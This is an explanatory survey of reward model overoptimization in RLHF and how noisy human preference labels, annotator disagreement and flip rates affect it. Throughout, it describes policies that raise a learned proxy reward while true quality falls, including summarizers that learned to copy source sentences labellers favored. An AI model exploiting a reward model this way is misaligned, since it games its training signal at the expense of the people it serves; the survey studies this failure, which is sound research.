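# Preference label noise and the severity of reward model overoptimization

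## How reward models are trained and how overoptimization is measured

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second, learned model, called the *reward model*. The answers improve with the score up to some point, after which the score keeps rising but the answers get worse. The reward model learns from human annotators, who read a prompt with two responses and label the better one. Annotators make mistakes and disagree, so some of these labels are wrong or contestable. Overoptimization happens even when every label is right, which makes it hard to tell how much the wrong labels add to it.

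### The training pipeline

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, by sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model. Lambert treats RLHF as one of several training methods, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is used for style and subtle preferences, which are hard to quantify.

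In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. They showed labellers two summaries of a post, asked which was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Each comparison is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. To build the reward model, they took a language model already fine-tuned on summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number for a given post and summary.

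A label gives only an order, while the reward model has to output a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference by a noise scale. A larger scale brings the probabilities closer to 50%, so the labels are more random.

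Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair the loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

Suppose the model scores response A two points above response B. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if the annotator chose B, in which case the update sharply narrows the gap between the scores. If 100 annotators judge the pair and 88 choose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap is about 2 points, so the gap reflects how often annotators agree. The formula therefore allows for some labels that favor the worse response, most often when the two responses are close.

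With a reward model in hand, developers have two common ways to optimize against it. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the policy's weights alone: one draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest *proxy reward*, meaning the score from the learned reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, typically through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in many small steps. The reward for PPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

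R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response loses reward if the new policy is much more likely to produce it than the old one was. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method that skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with a cross-entropy loss.

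### The gold-reward experiment

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization using human judges. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human judgments, so the systematic work uses no humans.

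Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that later experiments build on. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the *gold reward*. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy, in most runs a 1.2B model, against each proxy and scored the result with both models. Because the gold model can score any number of responses, they could track the gold reward throughout optimization, and they found that it rose to a peak and then fell.

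The labels in this experiment were deterministic, so the response with the higher gold reward always won, however small the margin. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried sampling labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, and that the results were noisier. The standard curves therefore show overoptimization with noise-free labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for adding wrong labels to the same design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

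Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and labelled the same 300,000 pairs both with the deterministic rule and by sampling from the Bradley–Terry formula. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of pairs, so the deterministic rule left out a lot of label noise. The share depends on how far apart the gold scores are, and both responses in each pair came from the same policy, so another set of pairs could give a quite different figure.

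Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Mistaken human labels fall under the second kind. Their curves are therefore best read as a baseline, showing the overoptimization that remains when the labels are perfect.

### KL distance and the standard curves

To compare runs, researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀, or *KL distance*. This is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over responses drawn from the optimized policy, the same quantity that the PPO penalty penalizes. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that if one samples from the initial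 policy until a response lands in some chosen set, the KL distance is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Accepting only the top sixteenth of responses therefore gives a KL distance of log 16, or 2.8 nats.

Best-of-n sampling has a closed formula. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a random response u is uniform. For the best of n responses it has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL distance is the average of the logarithm of that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so

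KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 8.4 at n = 12,500. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, which took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. The divergence grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt. A best-of-n curve may therefore show no decline only because it ends too early.

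The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, the policy has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL distance can never exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n becomes. The formula is a close approximation when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain a repeat, which is usually the case for long free-text answers.

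Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL distance and found that two simple curves fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first and β sets how soon it turns down, and both depend on the proxy reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or best-of-1,400. The researchers chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it on a run up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement-learning form fits them when win rates judged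 by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

KL distance is a reliable measure of optimization only within a single method. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n sampling did, both to reach the peak gold reward and to fall from it. A policy can also move a long way in directions that affect neither reward. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance, but the gold reward depended only on the distance, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

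### Three measures of severity

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines a single step of overoptimization as one in which the proxy reward rises and the gold reward falls. For a whole run, the *severity* of overoptimization has three separate measures:

- the *proxy–gold gap*, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward at a fixed amount of optimization;
- the position of the peak, meaning the KL distance or training step at which the gold reward is highest (earlier is worse);
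- the fall, meaning how far the gold reward drops from its peak by the end of the run.

They can disagree. The following numbers are invented, and show one policy optimized against three different reward models, A, B and C.

| KL distance (nats) | A: proxy | A: gold | B: proxy | B: gold | C: proxy | C: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
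| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The ranking of A, B and C depends on which measure is used and at how many nats. At 16 nats, A has the widest gap, 3.0 against 1.7 for B and 1.5 for C, but its gold reward never falls. C's gold reward peaks first, at 1 nat, and then loses only 0.1, while B's loses 0.7 from its peak, the most of the three. At 4 nats, however, B has the smallest gap and the highest gold reward in the whole table, so anyone who stopped there would choose it. B's gap is smaller than C's at 4 nats but larger at 16.

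The same conflict appears in real runs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against learned reward models and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Yet gold reward fell by only 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations across the runs, and in one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. Judged only by the fall in gold reward, these runs would look healthy, despite the large unmatched gain in proxy reward.

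*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical run in which the reward came from a written rubric instead of a learned reward model. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72% and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. These figures imply a final gold score of about 28%, so the gold score fell by only about 3 points while the gap grew by 15. In a companion run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

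Unlike the other two measures, the gap depends on the units of the proxy reward. Doubling every proxy score would change the gap, even though best-of-n sampling would still choose the same outputs, with the same gold reward. To fix the scale, Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the initial policy averages zero, scaled the gold reward to unit variance, and then rescaled each proxy until its predicted probabilities best matched those of the gold model. The last step was necessary because deterministic labels do not indicate how close a comparison was. Wang and colleagues instead express every reward in standard deviations of its scores on a common set of outputs, so their gaps cannot be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues. The choice of scale needs more care with noisy labels, because wrong labels change the spread of the proxy's scores. Comparing the gaps of reward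 models trained on clean and noisy labels means little until both are on the same scale.

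## Kinds of label noise

Studies of noisy labels usually assume that each preference pair has a correct label and describe how the recorded label comes to differ from it. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) models this as Q(recorded label | correct label), the probability of each recorded label given the correct one. Some noise is equally likely for every pair, while other noise depends on the pair or on the person labelling it. Differences of taste fit poorly with the assumption of a correct label, because two careful people can disagree without either being wrong.

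### Uniform flips and coin tosses

Take two responses A and B, and let p be the probability that an annotator who makes no mistakes prefers A. With *uniform flips*, every label has the same chance ε of ending up reversed. This chance is the *flip rate*, and the recorded label favors A with probability

P(label favors A) = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p

Let p be the probability that mistake-free annotators prefer response A to response B, and let ε be the probability that a label is flipped. If p is 90% and ε is 25%, A wins 70% of the labels. Flips pull A's share toward 50%, and at ε = 50% the labels carry no information. If ε is below 50%, the response that mistake-free annotators favor still wins most of the labels, so many labels for the same pair would reveal it.

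An experimenter can also replace a share of the labels, called the *replacement rate*, with labels chosen by coin toss. The coin toss gives the original label half the time, so the flip rate is half the replacement rate. Replacing 50% of the labels gives a 25% flip rate, and replacing all of them gives 50%.

Papers use words like "noise" and "corruption" for both the share of labels flipped and the share replaced at random, so equal percentages can mean very different amounts of noise. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) simulates human annotators with language models and reverses the simulated preference 25% of the time. Replacing half of the labels with coin tosses would produce the same noise, so a paper that reports 50% random labels may be no noisier than *AlpacaFarm*.

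In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), a noise rate of 50% means completely random labels, so the rates are flip rates. Adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Reading these as replacement rates would wrongly place the start of the steep losses at 20% flips. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite the result as a 30% loss for 10% more flips, which applies only at the highest noise rates.

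*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labels with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (significantly better). Its "random" corruption replaces a label with a uniform draw from the seven levels. This reverses a clear preference with probability 3/7 and turns it into a tie with probability 1/7, so corrupting 50% of the labels reverses about 21% of the clear preferences and turns another 7% into ties. At 100% random corruption, the reward model scored 0.532 and 0.452 on two benchmarks where guessing gives 0.5. The "systematic shift" corruption moves a label one level up or down with equal probability, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. At 100% systematic shift, the reward model scored 0.846 on the first benchmark, against 0.843 with clean labels.

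Uniform flips matter less when labels are used only to compare finished models. Dubois and colleagues leave the flips out of their evaluation because they don't change how the models rank. Under the flip formula, a 25% flip rate turns a true win rate of 60% into 55% and one of 70% into 60%, so the order stays the same.

### Noise that depends on the pair

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even annotators who make no mistakes sometimes pick the worse response. This *sampling noise* is why a third of the labels differed between the two label sets of Aouad and colleagues. If every pair had the same gap in score, a gap of about 0.7 would produce that rate. Aouad and colleagues drew each label only once, so the reward model saw the same label for a pair on every pass over the data.

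*Margin-dependent flips* follow the same pattern with an adjustable strength:

P(label favors the better response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/τ))

The temperature τ works like the noise scale of Aouad and colleagues and equals 1 for ordinary sampling noise. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested temperatures from 1 to 16 and, separately, uniform flips at 10%, 30% and 50%. Their labels record which of two preferences is stronger (whether A beats B by more than C beats D), so their noise levels don't translate into flip rates for ordinary preference pairs.

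The table gives the probability that a label favors the better response, calculated from the two formulas.

| Gap in score | Sampling noise (τ = 1) | Margin-dependent flips (τ = 4) | Sampling noise plus 25% uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 74% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 88% | 75% |

At a gap of 4 the two noisier columns are almost the same, so the two kinds of noise would be hard to tell apart using data with few clear-cut pairs. They differ more at a gap of 8, because uniform flips cap the probability at 75% however obvious the answer is, while margin-dependent flips become rare on obvious pairs. Labels at τ = 4 leave the ranking of the responses intact, since they are exactly what a Bradley–Terry annotator would give if all the scores were a quarter as large.

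*Instance-dependent noise* is the general case, in which each pair x has its own flip rate ε(x). Margin-dependent flips are one example. Xu and colleagues replace ε with ε(x) in the flip formula and predict ε(x) from the length of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model), and the margin between their scores. Long responses take annotators more effort to judge, and high-perplexity text is often hard to understand. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) states that preference data typically contain noise of this type, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas existing correction methods mostly assume uniform error rates.

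Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, work with labels on single responses, such as likes, and allow a separate rate for each direction. If μ(x) is the chance that a good response gets a bad label and ν(x) the chance that a bad response gets a good one, then

P(good label) = (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))·p(x) + ν(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the response is truly good. When the two rates are equal, this reduces to the flip formula.

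Pan and colleagues point out that noisy labels alone generally don't reveal such rates. Suppose A wins 70% of a very large number of labels. Mistake-free annotators might prefer A 70% of the time if no labels were flipped, 90% if a quarter were flipped, or always if 30% were flipped. Pan and colleagues distinguish these cases using a small set of clean labels, which they suggest collecting through expert audits or repeated annotation. But repeated annotation by the same error-prone group would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%.

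*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* compared three types of noise at equal rates on two tasks and found no significant differences in win rate. It concluded that the rate of noise matters but the type doesn't. However, win rates don't show where the gold reward peaked or how far it fell afterwards, so the type of noise could still affect the severity of overoptimization.

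### Noise that depends on the annotator

Some annotators flip more labels than others because they are careless, tired or poorly trained. Suppose ten people label equal shares of a dataset. Nine of them flip 5% of their labels and the tenth answers at random. The overall flip rate is 9.5%, and more than half of the wrong labels come from the tenth person. Researchers could identify that person if the dataset recorded who labelled each pair. Without those records, and with pairs assigned at random, the errors look like uniform flips.

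Dubois and colleagues modeled differences between people separately from inconsistency within one person. They represented the differences with 13 simulated annotators, built from different language models and prompts, and the inconsistency by flipping 25% of the labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other, but using it could lead to qualitatively different results, especially on overoptimization.

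Annotators may also simply want different things. Each annotator j then has a separate reward function r_j and prefers A with probability

P(j prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_j(A) − r_j(B))))

Suppose 60% of annotators put response A ahead of response B by 4 points, and the other 40% put B ahead by 4 points. A wins about 60% of the pooled labels, so a reward model fitted to them puts A ahead by only 0.4 points. It would learn the same gap if every annotator thought the responses were nearly equal.

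Asking the same annotators to label the same pairs again would distinguish the two situations. In both, two different annotators agree 52% of the time. If annotators have forgotten their first answers, those in the divided group repeat them 96% of the time, while those who see little difference between the responses repeat theirs only 52% of the time. This check isn't possible with a dataset that has only one label per pair.

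### Systematic error

A *systematic error* goes the same way whenever some feature is present, such as greater length. If f measures the feature and b the strength of the bias, the label favors A with probability

P(label favors A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + b·(f(A) − f(B)))))

Suppose A is better by 1 point, but only B has the feature, and the bias is worth 2 points. A wins only 27% of the labels, and collecting more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain. Uniform flips can't do this at any rate below 50%. Because the same feature recurs across many prompts, a reward model can also learn to reward it in general, which the policy can then exploit. The "systematic shift" of Afsharrad and colleagues is different, despite its name, because it moves labels in both directions at random.

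### Three worked pairs

Near-identical paraphrases are the simplest case. A visitor asks when a museum opens, and the two responses are "It opens at nine in the morning" and "It opens at 9 a.m." The gap between them is close to zero, so sampling noise is at its maximum and each response is preferred about half the time. Careless annotators and uniform flips have no effect, because flipping a 50/50 label leaves it 50/50. A small habit, such as picking the response on the left, could decide most of the labels. The correct label is a tie, which annotators can record on a seven-level scale but not with a binary label.

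Now suppose the question is how many days February had in 1900. One response explains in polished prose that 1900 is divisible by four, so it was a leap year and February had 29 days. The other just says "28 days", which is right, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The correct label here doesn't depend on taste. Mistakes depend on the pair, because spotting the error takes some knowledge, and on the annotator, who may not check. They also tend to favor the fluent response, so they are partly systematic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) mentions the same problem of people preferring a fluent wrong answer. If most annotators believe the explanation, the flip rate for this pair exceeds 50%, and a majority vote confirms the wrong label.

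The medical case is harder. Someone asks whether to see a doctor about a three-day headache. The cautious response recommends an appointment, while the direct one suggests rest and a painkiller and lists the symptoms that would call for a doctor. Both are medically accurate. Bista observes that people may like a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting and dislike it in a casual one, so labels will vary with the user each annotator imagines. Annotators' training matters too, because a nurse and a layperson may weigh the risks differently. Annotators can also flip labels through carelessness. Guidelines that tell them to prefer caution would make the labels agree, but someone who disagrees with the guidelines would call the result a systematic error. There is no correct label until someone specifies the user, the setting and the standard. However, omitting an important warning sign from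 the direct response would be a mistake whatever the annotators' tastes.

### Disagreement as error and as information

Many noise models treat disagreements like the one over the headache as error. Xu and colleagues assume that people share a general intention described by the Bradley–Terry model, and that noise usually comes from outside causes such as distraction or deliberate label tampering. Pan and colleagues discuss a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They concede that "neither criterion is universally dominant", but still assume that the true preference is for the practical response and count the opposite choice as noise. Shen and colleagues, writing about labels from language models, observe that errors are common when the labeller has to weigh several aspects of quality at once. People can also reasonably weigh the aspects differently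 in those cases.

There are good reasons to assume a correct label. A reward model gives each response one number, so training needs a single target. Without a correct label, one can't define a flip rate or judge whether a correction has worked. Careful reading also resolves some disagreements, as it would for the question about February 1900.

Bista takes the opposite view, that there may be no single correct preference, and cites earlier work by Casper and colleagues on unresolved normative disagreements. If so, cleaning the labels can do harm. In the 60–40 example, discarding the minority's labels would make a divided population look unanimous, and the reward model would then give A a large lead. Keeping all the labels in one pool doesn't respect both groups either, because the resulting gap of 0.4 describes neither. To use the disagreement as information, developers would have to record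 who holds which preference or what context each annotator had in mind.

A useful test is whether annotators would still disagree if they took more care and had better information. They probably would about the headache, but not about February 1900. A typical dataset probably contains both kinds of disagreement, so any rule that treats them alike will mishandle some cases.

In the experiments with a gold reward, every pair has a correct label by construction, so reversing that label is always an error. These experiments can measure how mistakes affect overoptimization, but they can't represent a population whose members have conflicting preferences. In such a population, a policy could keep gaining on one group's reward while losing on another's, and whether that counts as overoptimization depends on whose reward one takes as gold.

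## How often human annotators disagree and what flip rate that implies

Without a gold reward to define the correct labels, researchers can't count annotators' mistakes directly. Instead, they give the same pair to two people and record how often both make the same choice. This *agreement rate* is the usual evidence for how noisy preference data are. A 25% disagreement rate doesn't mean that 25% of the labels are wrong, because a mistake by either annotator is enough to produce a disagreement.

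### Published agreement rates

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people chose the same summary from a pair, excluding comparisons on which anyone was indifferent. On pairs written by one of their smaller models, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be noise. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

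Agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers compared two random samples from the same policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a model's summary with one written by a human. The team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest, so agreement may well be lower in less closely supervised projects.

Agreement was lower in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier OpenAI project in which people picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 46% of the time on summaries and 38% of the time on which continuation of a story was the most positive.

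Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, let annotators record a tie. They gave 209 pairs to two groups, one of experts (highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training) and one of external annotators hired from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict (better, same or worse) on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group recorded a tie and the other didn't. The paper also reports 64% agreement between the experts and a GPT-4 pipeline and presents this as a drop from 70%, but the two rates aren't comparable because the 85 pairs behind the 64% came mainly from cases on which the two human groups had disagreed.

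Reported agreement rates also change slightly when later papers cite them. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes 73% agreement between annotators for InstructGPT and 76% for the summarization data, but the original summarization paper gives 77%.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random between two responses agree half the time, while two people who choose at random among four agree only a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa puts such rates on one scale. If a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

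κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The table assumes every option is equally common, so c is 50%, 33% or 25%.

| Who labelled | Options | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with labellers, summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with labellers, sentiment | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
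| Stiennon and colleagues: labellers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: labellers with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Yan and colleagues: experts with external annotators | 3 | 70% | 0.55 |

By this measure, 60% agreement on four options is about as strong as 73% agreement on two, so the researchers in the two OpenAI projects agreed with each other about equally well. Agreement between researchers and hired labellers did improve.

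The assumption that labels are equally common is convenient but often wrong. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combined the judgments of several annotators on each pair in the MultiPref dataset, weighting them equally. The combined label favored response A on 60% of pairs and response B on 28%, with ties on the other 12%. Two people who drew labels at random in those proportions would agree 45% of the time, compared with 33% if the three labels were equally common. Kappa depends on this chance agreement, so an agreement rate published without the share of each label leaves kappa uncertain.

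### From agreement to flip rate

Suppose two annotators label a pair that has a correct answer, and each gets it wrong with probability ε, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², so

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

The equation also has a solution in which annotators are wrong more often than right. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the formula assumes that annotators do better than guessing. When the two options are equally common, 2a − 1 equals kappa, so the square root of kappa is 1 − 2ε, the factor by which uniform flips shrink a preference toward 50%.

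| Agreement | Disagreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 27.6% |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 63% | 37% | 24.5% |
| 72% | 28% | 16.8% |
| 73% | 27% | 16.1% |
| 77% | 23% | 13.3% |
| 85% | 15% | 8.2% |

Flipping 25% of the labels therefore does not accurately simulate annotators who disagree 25% of the time. Two sets of labels that each had 25% random flips would match on only 62.5% of pairs. Matching on 75% requires a flip rate of 14.6%. Here, a flip is any label that does not favor the better response, including those caused by the sampling noise that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for close pairs. An experimenter who samples labels from that formula and then adds flips at the rate in the table would count some of the noise twice.

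The 60% agreement in the first row is for choices between two options, so that row doesn't apply to the researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' four-way task, where 60% is much stronger agreement.

If the two annotators have different error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the relation becomes 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). For a labeller who agrees with an expert 77% of the time, the implied flip rate is 23% if the expert is never wrong, but 13% if the two are equally fallible. If the expert is one of the researchers, whose 73% agreement with each other implies a flip rate of 16%, the labeller's flip rate is about 10%. That would make the hired labellers more accurate than the researchers who trained them, but the standard errors are too wide to establish this.

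AlpacaFarm's human figure needs one more step. Dubois and colleagues compared a held-out annotator with the majority vote of the others, and the two disagreed 35% of the time. A majority is right more often than an individual, but it still makes mistakes. With three voters who err independently, it is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

m = 3ε² − 2ε³

If an individual annotator is wrong with probability ε and the majority with probability m, a held-out annotator disagrees with the majority when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of ε + m − 2εm. A disagreement rate of 35% then implies that ε is about 27% and m about 18%. The result is the same for four voters with ties broken by a coin toss. Treating the 35% as disagreement between two individuals would give an ε of 23%, and treating the majority as infallible would give 35%. On this calculation,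 the 25% flip rate in AlpacaFarm's simulation is close to what its human data imply, although differences among the simulation's 13 annotators add further disagreement.

### Close pairs and ties

The conversion formula assumes that every pair has the same flip rate ε. Real flip rates vary between pairs, so the formula underestimates their average. This happens because the measured agreement fixes the average of (1 − 2ε)² over the pairs, and the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

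The average flip rate also can't exceed the disagreement rate, as long as no pair has a flip rate above 50%. It reaches that limit if every pair is either so clear that nobody errs or so close that everybody guesses. With 75% agreement, the average flip rate therefore lies between 14.6% and 25%. At the upper end, all the wrong labels fall on the pairs where people were guessing. Uniform flips at 25% would also reverse a quarter of the labels on obvious pairs, so they would still be a harsher test than the human data justify.

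The test by Yan and colleagues allowed ties, which gives an idea of how much disagreement comes from close pairs. For pairs judged better or worse, they also report that 77% were consistent and 6.5% opposite. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the count presumably still includes pairs on which one of the groups recorded a tie. If so, both groups preferred the same response on about 112 pairs and opposite responses on 9, while only one group recorded a tie on 53 and both did on 35.

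When both groups had a preference, they contradicted each other on only 9 of 121 pairs, or 7%, which implies a flip rate of about 4%. If the test had forced them to choose and they had settled ties with a coin toss, they would have disagreed on about 53 of the 209 pairs. That is 75% agreement, similar to the two-way rates for summaries. Most of this disagreement would come from pairs that at least one group considered equal.

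The summarization data allow a rough check of whether the flip rate is the same for every pair. On a subset of pairs with enough repeated labels, Stiennon and colleagues compared the most common label among three labellers with the researchers' choice. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for a single labeller to 77% for the majority of three. If every pair had the same flip rate of about 17%, agreement should have risen to 78%. If every pair were either clear or a pure guess, it should have stayed at 72%, because taking the majority of three guesses doesn't improve accuracy.

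The result is much closer to the first case, though the paper gives no error bars for these two figures. It doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence on ties, because the agreement figures for summaries exclude comparisons on which someone was indifferent, and those are probably the closest ones. The simple formula may be a fair approximation for pairs on which annotators do have a preference.

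### Shared biases and differences of taste

The three-vote check also gives some evidence that annotators err independently, because voting would have helped much less if they had made the same mistakes. But the researchers provided the standard, so the check can't detect mistakes that annotators and researchers share.

Shared mistakes count as agreement, which makes labels look cleaner than they are. Suppose that on 10% of pairs a fluent but wrong answer fools everyone, and that on the rest each annotator errs independently 16% of the time. The true flip rate is 24%, but two annotators would agree on 76% of the pairs, and the formula would give a flip rate of 14%. Ziegler and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers strongly preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected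 that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Labellers who share such a shortcut can agree with each other while judging something other than quality.

Differences of taste distort the estimate in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split over two responses, any two annotators agree 52% of the time. The formula gives a flip rate of 40%, which would mean the entire minority was mistaken, although nobody made an error. Milder versions of this are probably common. Ziegler and colleagues observe that labellers often have to choose between flawed texts, such as a summary that leaves something out and another that contains an inaccuracy, and that even the researchers found it hard to label such texts consistently.

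The researchers in the summarization project agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. This suggests that many disagreements came from oversights or unclear criteria rather than fixed differences of taste. However, the 95% does not imply a flip rate of 3%, because people who have discussed a pair no longer judge it independently, and one may have given way to the other.

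Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, separate carelessness from taste with a simple model. An annotator judges a pair with care with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin, so 1 − η is that annotator's replacement rate. Let p be the share of careful people who prefer response A, and pₑ the probability that the expert prefers A. The annotator then agrees with the expert at the rate

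a = 1/2 + 2η·(p − 1/2)·(pₑ − 1/2)

When careful people are evenly split, agreement is 50% however attentive the annotator is. Suppose one annotator is careful 80% of the time and labels pairs on which 80% of careful people prefer the same response. Another is careful 60% of the time and labels pairs on which 85% do. Both guess at random when careless. If the expert is a careful member of the same population, both annotators agree with the expert about 64% to 65% of the time, although the second is careless twice as often. For three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of a person's labels to judge reliably how careful that person is.

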